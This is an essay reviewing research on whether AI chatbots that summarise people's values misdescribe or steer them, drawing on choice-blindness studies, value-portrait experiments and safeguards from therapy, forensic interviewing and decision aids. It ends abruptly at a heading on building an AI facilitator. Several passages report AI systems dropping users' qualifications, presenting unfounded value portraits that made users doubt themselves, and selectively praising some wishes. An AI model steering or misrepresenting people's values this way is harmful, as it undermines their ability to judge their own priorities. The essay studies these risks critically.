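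An AI-written summary deserves less trust than a form. If a chatbot distorts 10% of statements and the teacher slips on 2%, a mismatch between the summary and her memory is five times as likely to be the chatbot's error as hers. But the summary appears in the same window as her own words and uses some of them, so she may trust it as if she had written it.

She also has an advantage over the people in the experiments, because she can scroll up to her original messages and find the "probably" that the summary dropped. But the researchers reversed people's answers completely, whereas a chatbot is more likely to leave out a qualification, which is presumably harder to notice.

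### A 2026 version with AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested choice blindness in the kind of comparison that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. After four of each person's 20 choices, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

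| What researchers swapped | Study | Swaps that people noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two faces | Johansson and colleagues | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Ratings of moral statements | Hall and colleagues | 44% to 50% |
| Answers on election issues | Hall and colleagues | 22% |
| Answers on political proposals | Strandberg and colleagues | 48% (first experiment) |
| Choice between two AI answers | Wu | 9% |

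The 91% reflects how rarely people objected, but far fewer adopted the swapped answer. Only 21% of the justifications drew on its content. Another 34.5% matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were general enough to fit either answer. Four in ten participants showed some awareness of the swaps, but most of them didn't object at the time. A paid participant who thinks a website has made an error may write a justification anyway and continue.

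The texts were also short, unfamiliar and of no personal importance. Participants agreed with the dataset's judgments of which answer was better only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Many pairs were probably near ties, so missing a swap made little difference. AI models also classified the justifications, though Wu checked the results by hand. The study is better evidence about the ratings used to train chatbots than about how people react to a false statement of their values.

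### When an AI describes a person's values

In two studies, people received an account of their values and said how well it fitted. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people in their twenties chatted with Day, the chatbot that several participants suspected of having an agenda. On average, each person sent it about 159 messages over 24 days. Day's instructions were to act as a curious friend, with no mention of values. An AI model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory.

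The model's predictions matched people's own answers exactly 30% of the time and fell within one point 64% of the time. But on a six-point scale, two people rolling dice would also agree within one point quite often:

(6 exact matches + 10 one-point differences) / 36 = 44%

For whole values, the model's scores had a moderate correlation with people's own, about 0.58. Some of this agreement probably doesn't come from knowing the individual, because most people rate caring for others above having power over them. A fairer test would also compare each portrait with the other 19 participants' answers.

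Participants also compared a chart of the model's predictions with a chart of their own answers, without knowing which was which. Five of the 20 thought the AI's chart represented them better. One of the five then realised she had misread some questions, so the AI may have corrected a real error. A Korean participant thought her own chart was too cautious because people in her country tend to choose the middle of a scale.

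Another participant's response is more worrying. He had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, while the AI predicted 2. The subject had never come up in his chats, so the AI had no real evidence for its prediction. Its explanation, written in the first person as if by him, was that he didn't really think about the subject. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." The AI had mistaken his silence for indifference, and its fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer.

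He was not the only one. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants changed their understanding of themselves on the spot after reading the AI's reasoning. Several noticed at the time that they were trusting it too much. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers say they studied what people perceived, so this figure does not show that the portraits were correct.

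In *Memory with Meaning*, Saveur, Axelsson and colleagues (2024) at Delft University of Technology had a small robot talk with 54 people about their values on three different days. People chose what they would do in various situations, and each choice counted towards one of five values, such as achievement or benevolence. The robot based its later remarks about 28 people's values on these choices, and made random claims about the values of the other 26. Everyone then saw two profiles, one calculated from their choices and one in which the researchers had moved the scores to the wrong values.

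| What the robot had said about their values | Chose the real profile | Chose the fake profile |
|---|---|---|
| Based on their choices | 27 | 1 |
| Random | 12 | 14 |

Saveur and colleagues presume that the random claims affected people's judgment of their own values. That is plausible, but the design allows another explanation. People in the first group had already heard the robot describe them accurately, so they may have picked the profile that matched its description. The second group had no such help, and its 12 to 14 split is what guessing would produce. Testing whether people can recognise their own profile unaided would require a third group that received no feedback. Under either explanation, the 27 correct choices are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

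The two groups also found the robot about equally likeable, and the difference in how intelligent it seemed could have been due to chance. They did notice that the random version had learned less about them, but many still chose the wrong profile.

### Why recognition is weak evidence

People recognise themselves in descriptions written for nobody in particular. In 1949 Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students a personality test and, a week later, what each took to be an individual profile. They all received the same statements, mostly taken from an astrology book. One was that they had a good deal of unused ability. On average, the students rated the profile's accuracy at 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Later experiments found that people accept such descriptions more readily when the descriptions are flattering and seem to have been prepared for them personally, as AI-written summaries of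 a person's values usually are.

Values are especially easy to describe in this way because nearly everyone cares to some degree about nearly all of them. "You want to succeed, but not at the expense of the people close to you" fits most adults. The teacher's "impact", which could mean two things, is almost as vague. In *AI and My Values*, an AI also wrote answers from randomly generated values, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them. The ratings were around 3.5 out of 6, and some people gave middling ratings because the answers were pleasant and general enough to suit anyone.

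Suppose that 90% of people say "that's me" to an accurate portrait and 75% say it to a vague, flattering one. If the teacher thinks the two are equally likely, her own "that's me" should make her only 55% sure that she is looking at an accurate portrait:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75) = 0.55

A more informative test would show her five equally flattering portraits, four of them written for other people, and ask which is hers. She would pick the right one by chance only 20% of the time. Participants in the month-long study did have to tell some charts from their opposites, but that is easier, because people would also usually choose a description of the average person over its opposite.

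Even if she picked the right portrait, that would not show she held those values before the conversation. She might recognise it because she remembers what the chatbot said, as people in the robot study may have done.

### Were there values to find?

So far, this discussion has assumed that the teacher had priorities that a summary could get right or wrong. Many psychologists doubt that people have stored answers to most questions about what they prefer. They think people put a preference together while answering, and that how someone asks affects the result. A preference formed this way is called a constructed preference.

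The classic evidence comes from an experiment on gambling that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. One pair of bets was:

- Bet A: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Bet B: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Their average payoffs are almost identical:

A: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95

B: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94

When people chose between such bets, they often took the safer one. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often asked more for the riskier one. Of 173 people, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price starts people thinking about the size of the prize. If people were reading off a stored ranking, the two methods would not disagree so consistently in the same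 direction.

In a 1991 article subtitled *Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme views. The first is that people have a clear answer to any question about their values, and the researcher's job is to ask without distorting the answer. The second is that people have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have a ready answer when a question was familiar and they had direct experience of the options. The teacher has direct experience of only one option, knowing the classroom very well but never having been a deputy head.

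There is also good evidence that values and political attitudes can last for years. In a study of young Italian adults, Michele Vecchione and colleagues found that those who gave a value more weight than their peers did at age 20 still tended to do so at 28. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which people's party loyalties stayed the same over nearly four decades, and only a minority of their political attitudes fluctuated. Such patterns would be hard to explain if people made up all their values on the spot.

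These findings are compatible, because broad values can be stable while priorities change from one decision to another. In the robot study, people gave conformity more weight at school than at home, and more at home than among friends. Someone could show this pattern for years, and a single conformity score would still be inaccurate for her in most settings.

The teacher therefore probably arrived caring about both her pupils and her influence, but without a ready answer to how much of one she would give up for the other. A facilitator can misdescribe what she already cares about, but there may have been no answer about the trade-off to misdescribe until she began to construct one with the facilitator's help. The facilitator can still steer her, because other competent facilitators might have helped her construct a different answer.

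### Four accounts of a value being one's own

If people construct some of their priorities in conversation, we can't tell whether a value is their own just by asking whether they held it before. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value a person's own, and four accounts are useful here.

The simplest account of what makes a value the teacher's own is that she held it before the conversation. This is the right way to test whether the conversation manufactured the value, but it is too strict as an account of ownership because it excludes anything she comes to care about later. It also counts as her own any value her parents drilled into her before she could question it.

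A second view is that a value is hers if she endorses it on reflection. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A drug addict, for example, may want the drug and also want to stop wanting it. He argued that a desire is fully a person's own when she wants it to move her to act. On this view, the teacher's wish for influence is her own if she is glad to have it, wherever it came from.

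Alfred Mele's 1995 story of Ann and Beth challenges this. Ann is a philosopher who chose to devote herself to her work. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight. When Beth reflects the next morning, she endorses her new devotion to work as sincerely as Ann endorses hers. Most people would still say that the values are Ann's own but not Beth's.

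On John Christman's account, whether a value is a person's own depends on how it arose. In a 1991 article he proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that formed it had she paid attention to that process. She must also be able to reflect on the process reasonably well, without deceiving herself and without the influence itself impairing her judgment. Beth would presumably have resisted the brainwashers. The teacher might not object to learning how school policy affects her pupils, but might well object to a chatbot that praised one of her wishes and ignored the other.

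A fourth test is whether the person still holds the value later and after working with other facilitators. This test is the easiest to carry out, and comparing facilitators measures steering directly. But Beth might keep her values for decades, through any number of counsellors. The teacher could also lose a value she really held, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

The accounts give different verdicts on the same cases:

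| Account | The teacher learns how policy affects pupils and comes to value shaping it | Brainwashers give Beth new values |
|---|---|---|
| She held it before | Not her own | Not her own |
| She endorses it on reflection | Her own | Her own |
| She would accept how it arose | Her own | Not her own |
| It survives time and other facilitators | Probably her own | Her own |

Only the account based on how the value arose separates the two cases as most people would. That is a good reason to prefer it, although it shares a difficulty with the endorsement account.

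### The circularity objection

When the teacher decides whether to endorse a value, she has to judge it by some standard. If the conversation also changed her standards, her endorsement proves little. Suppose the chatbot has persuaded her that ambition is a sign of maturity. When asked whether she is happy to value leadership, she says yes because she thinks a mature person would be. Something similar happened in the Swedish election study, where people looked at a false total and accepted it as a summary of their views.

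Defenders of endorsement can reply that people always reflect using values they already hold. The teacher's other standards also came from parents, friends, books and schools. If outside influence disqualified a value, nobody would have any values of their own. People can still examine one value in the light of others, and then examine those in turn, without setting all their values aside at once.

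This reply is correct but incomplete, and it suggests a way to make the test less circular. The teacher's endorsement counts for more if it rests on standards the conversation did not influence. She could ask how leadership fits with what she has admired in colleagues over the years, or discuss it with a friend who has different hopes for her. If leadership appeals to her only when she thinks about it in the chatbot's terms, the endorsement is weak. The test would be less useful for someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for years, because they may have few such standards left.

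A version of the objection also applies to the account based on how the value arose. If the teacher has come to love the idea of being deputy head, she may forgive whatever led her to it. Liking a result can make people more tolerant of the method. This seemed to happen with the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues, who preferred AI-assisted text despite its distortions.

Researchers could avoid this problem by having people judge the method before they know which way it pushed them. A researcher could ask the teacher whether she would accept help from a facilitator who praises some of her wishes and passes over others, without saying which ones. If she says no, and the transcript shows that the facilitator did this, her pleasure at the outcome should not decide whether the help was acceptable. She may still keep the value, but with a better idea of where it came from.

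### When a change of values is legitimate

A facilitator that tried never to change anyone's values would also do harm, because people often set out to acquire values they don't yet have. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet see what is good about it, so she may at first listen to get a good grade. If the class succeeds, she will have a reason to listen that she couldn't have fully understood when she enrolled.

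Her love of music is new, and her teacher certainly influenced it. It still seems to be her own, because she knew what she was trying to become, did much of the work herself and could have stopped. None of this was true of Beth. Some of it was true of the schoolteacher, who asked for the conversation and could leave whenever she liked. But she had asked what she already valued, and did not know that the replies were also encouraging her to value something new.

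Freedom to change also matters because people are sometimes wrong about what is worth caring about. An accurate portrait can limit that freedom. *AI and My Values* warns that a system could record someone's state during exam stress or a period of social anxiety and keep treating it as part of who she is.

Putting values into a few words or numbers carries a related risk. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when a simplified measure replaces the richer value behind it. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about the number of steps instead. Similarly, a student who keeps seeing "being successful: 4 out of 7" on a GROW dashboard may work on raising the score and think less about what success means to her. The score is useful because it is simple and easy to compare from week to week, but it leaves out whatever she could not say in a short answer.

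With a decision like this, the teacher may learn more from trying the job than from reflecting further. If she could act as deputy for a term, she would find out what the work is like and whether she misses her pupils, and she could still go back. Her values might change during that term in ways that neither she nor a chatbot could have predicted from what she cares about now.

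## Safeguards from therapy and investigative interviewing

Therapists, police interviewers and genetic counsellors have tried to help people speak for themselves without putting words in their mouths. Some of their safeguards reduce the helper's influence, while others only make it easier to detect afterwards, which is useful but doesn't undo it.

### What professional bodies told therapists

In 1993, the British Psychological Society and the American Psychological Association each convened a working group on recovered memories, with three clinicians and three memory researchers. The British group met for ten months, agreed on a short report and published it with guidelines in 1995. *Final Conclusions of the APA Working Group on Investigation of Memories of Childhood Abuse* (1997) shows that the American group's members could not agree on many issues.

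Davies, Morton and colleagues (1998), in *Recovered Memories in Theory and Practice*, describe the American dispute. The clinicians thought the researchers did not understand clinical practice, and the researchers thought the clinicians ignored how ordinary therapeutic questions could contaminate a memory. Three of the four writers had served on the British group, so they were not neutral, but they fairly complained that the American report gave clinicians no concrete guidance for their own work.

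The Americans did agree on some basic points. According to the American Psychological Association's 1995 *Questions and answers about memories of childhood abuse*, most people who were sexually abused as children remember at least part of it. A forgotten memory can return, but people can also form convincing memories of events that never happened, and nobody can tell the two apart without outside evidence.

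Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists produced the most detailed advice. *Reported recovered memories of child sexual abuse*, which the College's council approved in June 1997, tells psychiatrists to avoid techniques based on the expectation that a patient was abused but does not remember it. The techniques it lists are interviews under sedative drugs, hypnosis, regression, guided imagery, "body memories", literal dream interpretation and journaling. The advice is meant to prevent suggestion and repeated imagining, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Hypnosis does not make recall more accurate, and in the pooled implantation experiments, false memories were about twice as common when the procedure encouraged people to imagine the event. There is much less evidence about journaling, which is probably risky mainly when someone uses it to search for an event she expects to find.

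The College also ruled out diagnosing forgotten abuse from a checklist of symptoms. This limits the therapist's expectations, and it has strong support because the symptoms on such lists are common in people who were never abused.

Other advice concerned the therapist's state of mind. The British Psychological Society's 1995 guidelines asked therapists to tolerate uncertainty and to consider that a recovered memory might be literally true, metaphorically true, or the product of fantasy or a dream. The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Therapies Focused on Memories of Childhood Physical and Sexual Abuse* (2000) tells psychiatrists not to prejudge the cause of a patient's difficulties. It adds that when there is no outside evidence, treatment may help patients reach their own conclusions or adapt to not knowing. Such advice should make therapists less likely to press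 for one answer, but there is little direct evidence that it changes what they ask.

Informed consent is meant to correct the patient's expectations. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain a therapy early on and, if the technique is not well established, to describe its risks and the alternatives. Consent only helps if the explanation is accurate, and Holly Ramona asked for her amytal interview after an unfounded assurance about the drug. Even an accurate warning may not be enough, since biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes even when people were warned about them.

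Corroboration can expose a false memory but can't prevent one. The College encourages patients to look for it if they are thinking of confronting the person they accuse. In the editorial *Recovered memory*, Brandon, the chair of the College's working group, urges psychiatrists to interview an independent informant wherever possible. Corroboration is the best available check on a memory, but abuse often leaves no evidence.

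In its recommendations, the College warns that patients respond to subtle suggestion and reinforcement, whether or not the doctor intends any. But it does not include the safeguard of asking psychiatrists to record sessions or write down what a patient remembered before treatment. Without such a record, a psychiatrist who influences a patient unintentionally is unlikely to find out.

### Where they disagreed

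The College's specialist sections could not agree on the full report behind the guidelines, according to NZ Skeptics' *Recovering Memory Banned by Psychiatrists* (1998). The College therefore adopted only the guidelines, and the report's writers published it under their own names. *Recovered memories of childhood sexual abuse* (Brandon, Boakes and colleagues, 1998) concludes that memories recovered after long amnesia have a "high probability" of being false, especially if someone used extraordinary means to recover them. The British Psychological Society's group had concluded only that genuine and false recovered memories were both likely to occur, according to *False memories of childhood abuse* (Brewin and Andrews, 2017). The Independent reported that a spokesman for the British False Memory Society, which represents accused families, called the psychologists' report "badly flawed".

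The bodies also differed over what a therapist should do with her own doubts. The College says a psychiatrist should normally explore them with the patient. But *Recovered Memories of Childhood Trauma*, from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS), says the patient must decide what happened. It adds that therapy should not reinforce a false belief that someone was abused, or a false belief that they were not. The 1997 *Guidelines for the Treatment of Adults Abused or Possibly Abused as Children* tell practitioners neither to suggest memories of abuse nor to suppress them.

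A therapist who voices doubts can steer a patient as much as one who voices belief. The College partly allows for this. It accepts that a psychiatrist may leave a memory unquestioned while the patient discusses it only in therapy, though the psychiatrist then risks helping to build a life story on a false belief. Once the patient plans to accuse someone, the memory's accuracy matters to other people too.

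Too much caution also does harm. In *False memories*, Mollon saw society swinging between playing down sexual abuse and exaggerating it. Ordinary counselling doesn't seem to damage memory, at least for abuse that someone already remembers. *Psychological Counseling and Accuracy of Memory for Child Sexual Abuse (2018)* followed 71 victims whose cases had gone to prosecution. Ten to 16 years later, those who had received counselling at the time answered more questions about the abuse correctly and, in corroborated cases, reported fewer things that had not happened. Counselling wasn't randomly assigned, and the children who received it may have had more supportive families. But the result is a good reason not to treat all therapy as a threat to memory.

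The disagreement continued through later revisions. The British Psychological Society drafted new guidelines in 1999, and in 2008 it issued guidelines on memory and the law that defined a memory expert as someone memory researchers recognise as one of their own. In a letter titled *Spot of publicity on memory and the law*, clinical psychologist Skinner (2024) complains that this definition helped lawyers challenge clinicians who testified for people alleging abuse. The Society later retired the guidelines. A group it set up to update them could not agree, and in 2024 the Society adopted a British Academy report instead.

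The advice's effect on practice is unclear. The share of American therapy clients who recovered memories of abuse fell by about half after the early 1990s, but the guidelines coincided with lawsuits and bad publicity. Brandon told reporters that British psychiatrists who ignored the College's rules could lose their right to train others or be reported to the regulator. He acknowledged, however, that most people offering recovered-memory therapy were not psychiatrists.

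### Orne's rules for forensic hypnosis

Courts had already faced a similar problem when American police began using hypnosis to help witnesses remember crimes. In one New Jersey case, an attacker stabbed Jane Sell while she was asleep in her apartment, and she could not identify him. A psychiatrist hypnotised her with two police officers and a medical student in the room. One officer asked whether the attacker was her former husband, Paul Hurd. She said yes. After coming out of hypnosis she felt uneasy about her answer, but she formally identified him a few days later.

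In *State v. Hurd* (1981), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that hypnotised witnesses could testify "subject to strict safeguards". The court took six rules from Martin Orne, a psychologist who had studied how people respond to what a researcher seems to expect.

| Rule | Influence it limits or exposes |
|---|---|
| An experienced psychiatrist or psychologist conducts the session | Careless suggestion |
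| That person does not regularly work for either side | A stake in the answer |
| Someone records everything the police or lawyers tell the hypnotist beforehand | Expectations the hypnotist picked up from the case |
| The witness describes what she remembers before hypnosis | Later additions that pass for original memories |
| Someone records all contact between hypnotist and witness | Leading questions and approval |
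| Nobody else is present | Cues from onlookers |

The fourth rule also applies to the questioning. Kingston's guide for police, *Admissibility of Post hypnotic testimony* (1987), explains that the hypnotist should not add new elements to the witness's description. Sell's session broke several of the rules, so the court excluded her identification.

### Why courts gave up on the rules

New Jersey kept the rules for 25 years, until its Supreme Court abandoned them in *State v. Clarence M. Moore* (2006). In 1986, a man raped a woman, M.A., in her dark bedroom. She told police she had seen him only once. Before the hypnosis, she told the psychologist that there had been enough light to make out shadows and outlines but no detail, and that without her contact lenses, anything a couple of feet away was a blur. During the hypnosis, the psychologist told her that she would remember the face "crystal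 clear". A few days later she picked out a photograph of Clarence Moore, and at the trial she was certain of her identification. When a lawyer reminded her of what she had said about her eyesight, she replied, "before I was hypnotized that was accurate".

The psychologist had recorded most of the session and had asked for her account beforehand. Those records exposed the contradiction, but they did not make her identification more reliable, and the jury convicted Moore with almost no other evidence against him. A federal court later overturned the conviction, mainly because of misconduct by the prosecutor.

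The court rejected the rules for several reasons. The rules control what the hypnotist does, but not what the witness expects. M.A. had suggested hypnosis herself because she thought it would help, and in a 1999 survey 88% of the public agreed to some extent that hypnosis lets people remember accurately what they otherwise could not. Hypnosis also tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate, as even the prosecution's expert accepted. A witness who sincerely believes a false memory is very hard to cross-examine. And once she has mixed her earlier memories with those that came up under hypnosis, it may be impossible for anyone, including her, to separate them.

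Orne had reached much the same conclusion. In 1984 he and three colleagues wrote that the rules helped hypnotists conduct a session properly, but could not stop people from confusing distorted memories with what they had recalled earlier, or from trusting those distorted memories too much.

The rules were also hard to enforce. The judge at Moore's trial ruled that the session had complied with them. The Supreme Court later found that the psychologist had often worked for prosecutors and that his promise of a clear memory was suggestive enough by itself to taint the witness's testimony. One Supreme Court judge agreed that the session broke the rules but thought the court should have kept the rules in place.

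By then, 26 states had some form of ban on testimony from hypnotised witnesses, nine decided case by case, six required safeguards and four generally allowed it. Texas barred evidence from police hypnosis in 2023, too late to help Charles Flores, who is on death row there. A neighbour of the victim had described two white men with long hair. A police officer who had never hypnotised anyone then hypnotised her. Thirteen months after the murder, she identified Flores, a Hispanic man who says he had short hair, for the first time, in court. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2026 (Ashby, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate’s hypnosis appeal*).

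The failure of Orne's rules shows that independence and recording can't make up for a suggestive method. They may help much more when combined with a less suggestive one.

### Open questions for children

The best-tested method for avoiding suggestion comes from interviews with children who may have been abused. Michael Lamb and colleagues developed it in the 1990s at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, and interviewers call it the NICHD protocol. It scripts much of the interview:

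1. The interviewer explains the ground rules. The child may say "I don't know" and should correct the interviewer's mistakes.
2. They talk about something neutral, such as a recent birthday, so that the child can practise describing an event in detail.
3. The interviewer asks the child to explain why they are talking today, without mentioning abuse.
4. If the child describes an incident, the interviewer asks for everything that happened, from beginning to end.
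5. The interviewer returns to things the child has mentioned and asks to hear more about them.
6. Only near the end does the interviewer ask closed questions, and only about important details that are still missing.

The main safeguard is the order of the questions:

| Type of prompt | Example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | First, and as often as possible |
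| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a car. Tell me about the car." | After the child has mentioned it |
| Directive question | "What colour was the car?" | When invitations leave a gap |
| Option-posing question | "Was anyone else in the car?" | As late as possible, then back to an invitation |
| Suggestive question | "He told you to get in the car, didn't he?" | Never |

An option-posing question supplies possible answers, which someone responding to an open invitation has to come up with herself. A child who doesn't know the answer may pick one of the options anyway. The chatbot's opening question to the teacher, about influence, income or time with pupils, was option-posing.

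In 2007 Lamb and colleagues reviewed field studies from four countries. Interviewers who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open prompts, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones, as interviewers in comparable cases who did not. This is strong evidence that the protocol changes what interviewers do, but less direct evidence that it makes children's accounts more accurate, because investigators seldom know exactly what happened. Some evidence on accuracy comes from laboratory studies, where researchers do know what happened and children's answers to open prompts are usually more accurate than their answers to closed ones.

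Open prompts can still steer a conversation. An interviewer who asks to hear more about the car has chosen the car over everything else the child mentioned. If the teacher says she would like more influence but would miss her pupils, "Tell me more about the influence" is an open prompt, but it directs her to the influence rather than the pupils.

They may also draw out too little. Many abused children say nothing when an interviewer first asks, so Lamb, Irit Hershkowitz and colleagues revised the protocol to add more encouragement. Interviewers thank children for their effort and acknowledge their feelings, but do not praise particular statements. In a 2014 study of 426 children whose abuse other evidence had confirmed, the revision raised the share who reported it from about half to nearly 60%. Interviewers can therefore be warm without favoring particular answers, though doing so takes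 care.

### How quickly interviewers relapse

Interviewers can know the rules and still not follow them. In 1999 Amye Warren and colleagues tested experienced interviewers before and after a ten-day course. The interviewers knew more about good interviewing afterwards, but still asked much the same kinds of question. A British study by Aldridge and Cameron that year also found that a week of training made little difference.

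Interviewers seem to improve when they get regular feedback on real interviews. Lamb's team had experts go through transcripts with the interviewers and point out where an open prompt would have been better. The team reported in 2002 that within six months of the feedback ending, the interviewers were using fewer open prompts and more option-posing and suggestive ones.

Closed questions are probably tempting because they are easy to think of and get quick answers, while an open prompt can lead to an awkward silence. An interviewer also gets no sign that a question was leading, since the child answers either way. The British and American bodies recommended training therapists about suggestion, but on this evidence, training without continued checks would not have changed much.

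### The cognitive interview

Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help adult witnesses remember more without hypnosis. The interviewer asks the witness to think back to the surroundings and her feelings at the time, and to report everything, even details that seem trivial. Later she may describe the events in a different order or from another position. The interviewer interrupts as little as possible and bases follow-up questions on what the witness has already said.

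In a 1989 field test, seven robbery detectives in Miami were trained in the cognitive interview. After the training, they obtained 47% more information than before, and 63% more than untrained colleagues. Where another witness could confirm the details, well over 90% proved correct, both before and after the training. The study was small and not randomized, but laboratory studies had similar results. A 1999 review by Günter Köhnken and colleagues found that people recalled many more correct details in a cognitive interview than in a standard one, and slightly more incorrect ones. About 85% of the details were correct in cognitive interviews, compared with 82% in standard ones.

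A higher accuracy rate can still mean more errors. If a standard interview produced 50 details and a cognitive interview 80, those rates would give 9 wrong details in the first and 12 in the second.

The cognitive interview limits suggestion because the content comes from the witness. The evidence for it is strong when the witness knows she experienced the event. Using it to search for an event nobody is sure happened would be risky, because asking someone to picture the scene is then much like guided imagery. Asking a witness to describe the event as if she had seen it from another position invites some invention even when the event was real, and many police officers skip that step.

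Both interviews are designed to recover facts. Open questions work well when the teacher is describing her last good day at work from memory. But when asked what she values most, she may have no answer to recall, and an interviewer who offers no suggestions may leave her stuck.

### Rules against imposing values

A duty in the American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics applies more directly to her case. Counsellors should be aware of their own values, avoid imposing them, and seek training in areas where they risk doing so.

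The code works best against open pressure, such as a counsellor telling a client that her divorce is wrong, which the client can complain about and an ethics board can judge. It is much weaker against influence that neither of them notices, because a counsellor can hardly avoid imposing a value that she takes for ordinary good sense. Kelly's review found that clients tend to move towards their therapists' values, and nothing suggests that those therapists were trying to convert anyone. No trial seems to have tested whether such a code reduces this drift.

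### Genetic counselling

Genetic counsellors help people decide whether to have a genetic test and what to do about the result, which can mean deciding whether to continue a pregnancy. They made nondirectiveness a central ideal of their profession, partly in reaction to the eugenics movement, which had pressed people not to have children it considered unfit. A nondirective counsellor explains the facts and options, helps clients think through what each option would mean for them, and does not recommend a choice.

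In a 1997 study of whether counsellors managed this, Susan Michie, Theresa Marteau and colleagues coded transcripts of 131 consultations for three kinds of directive statement. The average consultation contained 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluations of what the client thought, felt or did, and 1.7 statements that selectively reinforced something the client had said. Neither the counsellors, the clients nor the coders described the counselling as uniformly nondirective.

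Some directive statements, such as advice to bring a relative's medical records to the next appointment, don't steer the decision. Still, more than 13 such statements per consultation is a lot for people who aimed to make none, and many counsellors know they fall short. In another 1997 survey, by Dianne Bartels and colleagues, 96% of counsellors considered nondirectiveness important, but 72% said they were sometimes directive.

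Who does the counselling may also affect what people decide. In 2002 Marteau and colleagues studied 111 European pregnancies in which a test had found Klinefelter syndrome, an extra X chromosome in boys that often has mild effects. Women were more likely to continue the pregnancy if only a genetics specialist had counselled them. This could reflect steering by either group, but women were not assigned to professionals at random, and specialists probably knew more about how mild the condition can be. The other professionals may have described it less accurately, which would be a difference in competence rather than steering.

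Some critics think the ideal of withholding every opinion is wrong as well as hard to meet. A frightened client who asks what the counsellor would do may feel abandoned if she gets only another question. Many counsellors now put more weight on helping clients reason about their own values than on withholding opinions. That seems sensible, but it gives counsellors more opportunities to influence the reasoning.

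### Motivational interviewing without a goal

Motivational interviewers normally draw out a client's reasons for changing. But some decisions, such as whether to adopt a child or donate a kidney to a relative, have no direction that a counsellor ought to favour. For these, Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to deliberately choose to stay neutral and to use the same skills evenly. The counsellor asks about the advantages and disadvantages of each option with equal interest, and reflects back and summarises both sides.

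This safeguard addresses selective reinforcement and the choice of considerations. Glynn and Moyers's experiment suggests that it is feasible, because the same counsellors drew out less talk of change when they stopped favouring such talk. But the experiment did not show that the even-handed approach was free of influence.

Giving both sides equal attention can also influence what people decide. In a 2015 review, Miller and Gary Rose concluded that when people are undecided about a change, exploring the pros and cons evenly tends to weaken their commitment to making it. One possible reason is that if someone arrives with six reasons to change and two against, spending ten minutes on each side makes her think of more reasons against, so the sides look more equal than they did before. A counsellor could instead ask for all the reasons on both sides and let the client decide how long to spend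 on each, but the client might then talk longest about the reasons that were easiest to put into words.

### Balance in patient decision aids

Patients often have to choose between treatments that suit different priorities. Surgery, for example, may bring more relief than other treatments but carry more risk. A decision aid is a booklet, video or website that explains the options and helps a patient work out which outcomes matter most to her. Because its content is fixed in advance, people can inspect it for bias before any patient uses it.

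An international group of researchers, clinicians, patients and policymakers published quality standards for these aids in 2006. The standards ask developers to:

- list all the options, including doing nothing where that is reasonable
- describe the good and bad features of each option in equal detail
- give the chances of each outcome for the same number of people over the same period
- present chances both ways, for example as 90 in 100 people who have no side effects and 10 in 100 who do
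- say who paid for the aid and whether they stand to gain from a particular choice

These rules limit suggestion and one-sided selection. The evidence that decision aids help patients is strong. A 2024 Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues covered 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge about their options than people who received usual care, and they were about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

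That last figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the aids were neutral. Researchers usually ask patients about their values around the time of the decision, so an aid that shifted a patient's values and choice in the same direction would count as a success. To rule that out, researchers would have to ask patients about their values before they saw the aid and compare aids written by teams with different views.

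Decision aids can also change what people choose. In the review's 2017 edition, patients who used one chose major elective surgery about 14% less often, though the result was only borderline statistically significant. The aids may have been biased against surgery, or usual care biased in favour of it. Better-informed patients might also simply want less surgery.

A text can describe both sides in equal detail and still sway readers through the order in which it presents them. In 2010 Peter Ubel and colleagues gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer a decision aid about tamoxifen, a drug that can help prevent it. Women who read about the risks first thought more favourably of the drug than women who read about the benefits first, although both groups received the same facts. The difference disappeared among women who also received information about other risks to their health. The researchers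 found this bias by randomly varying the order and comparing what readers thought, because checking the text for one-sided statements could not have revealed it.

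## Building and testing an AI facilitator

A developer could build most of these safeguards into a single chatbot session. The one proposed here is for decisions like the teacher's. Good evidence from therapy or interviewing supports some of its parts, but nobody appears to have tested them together in an AI facilitator.

### Before the AI speaks

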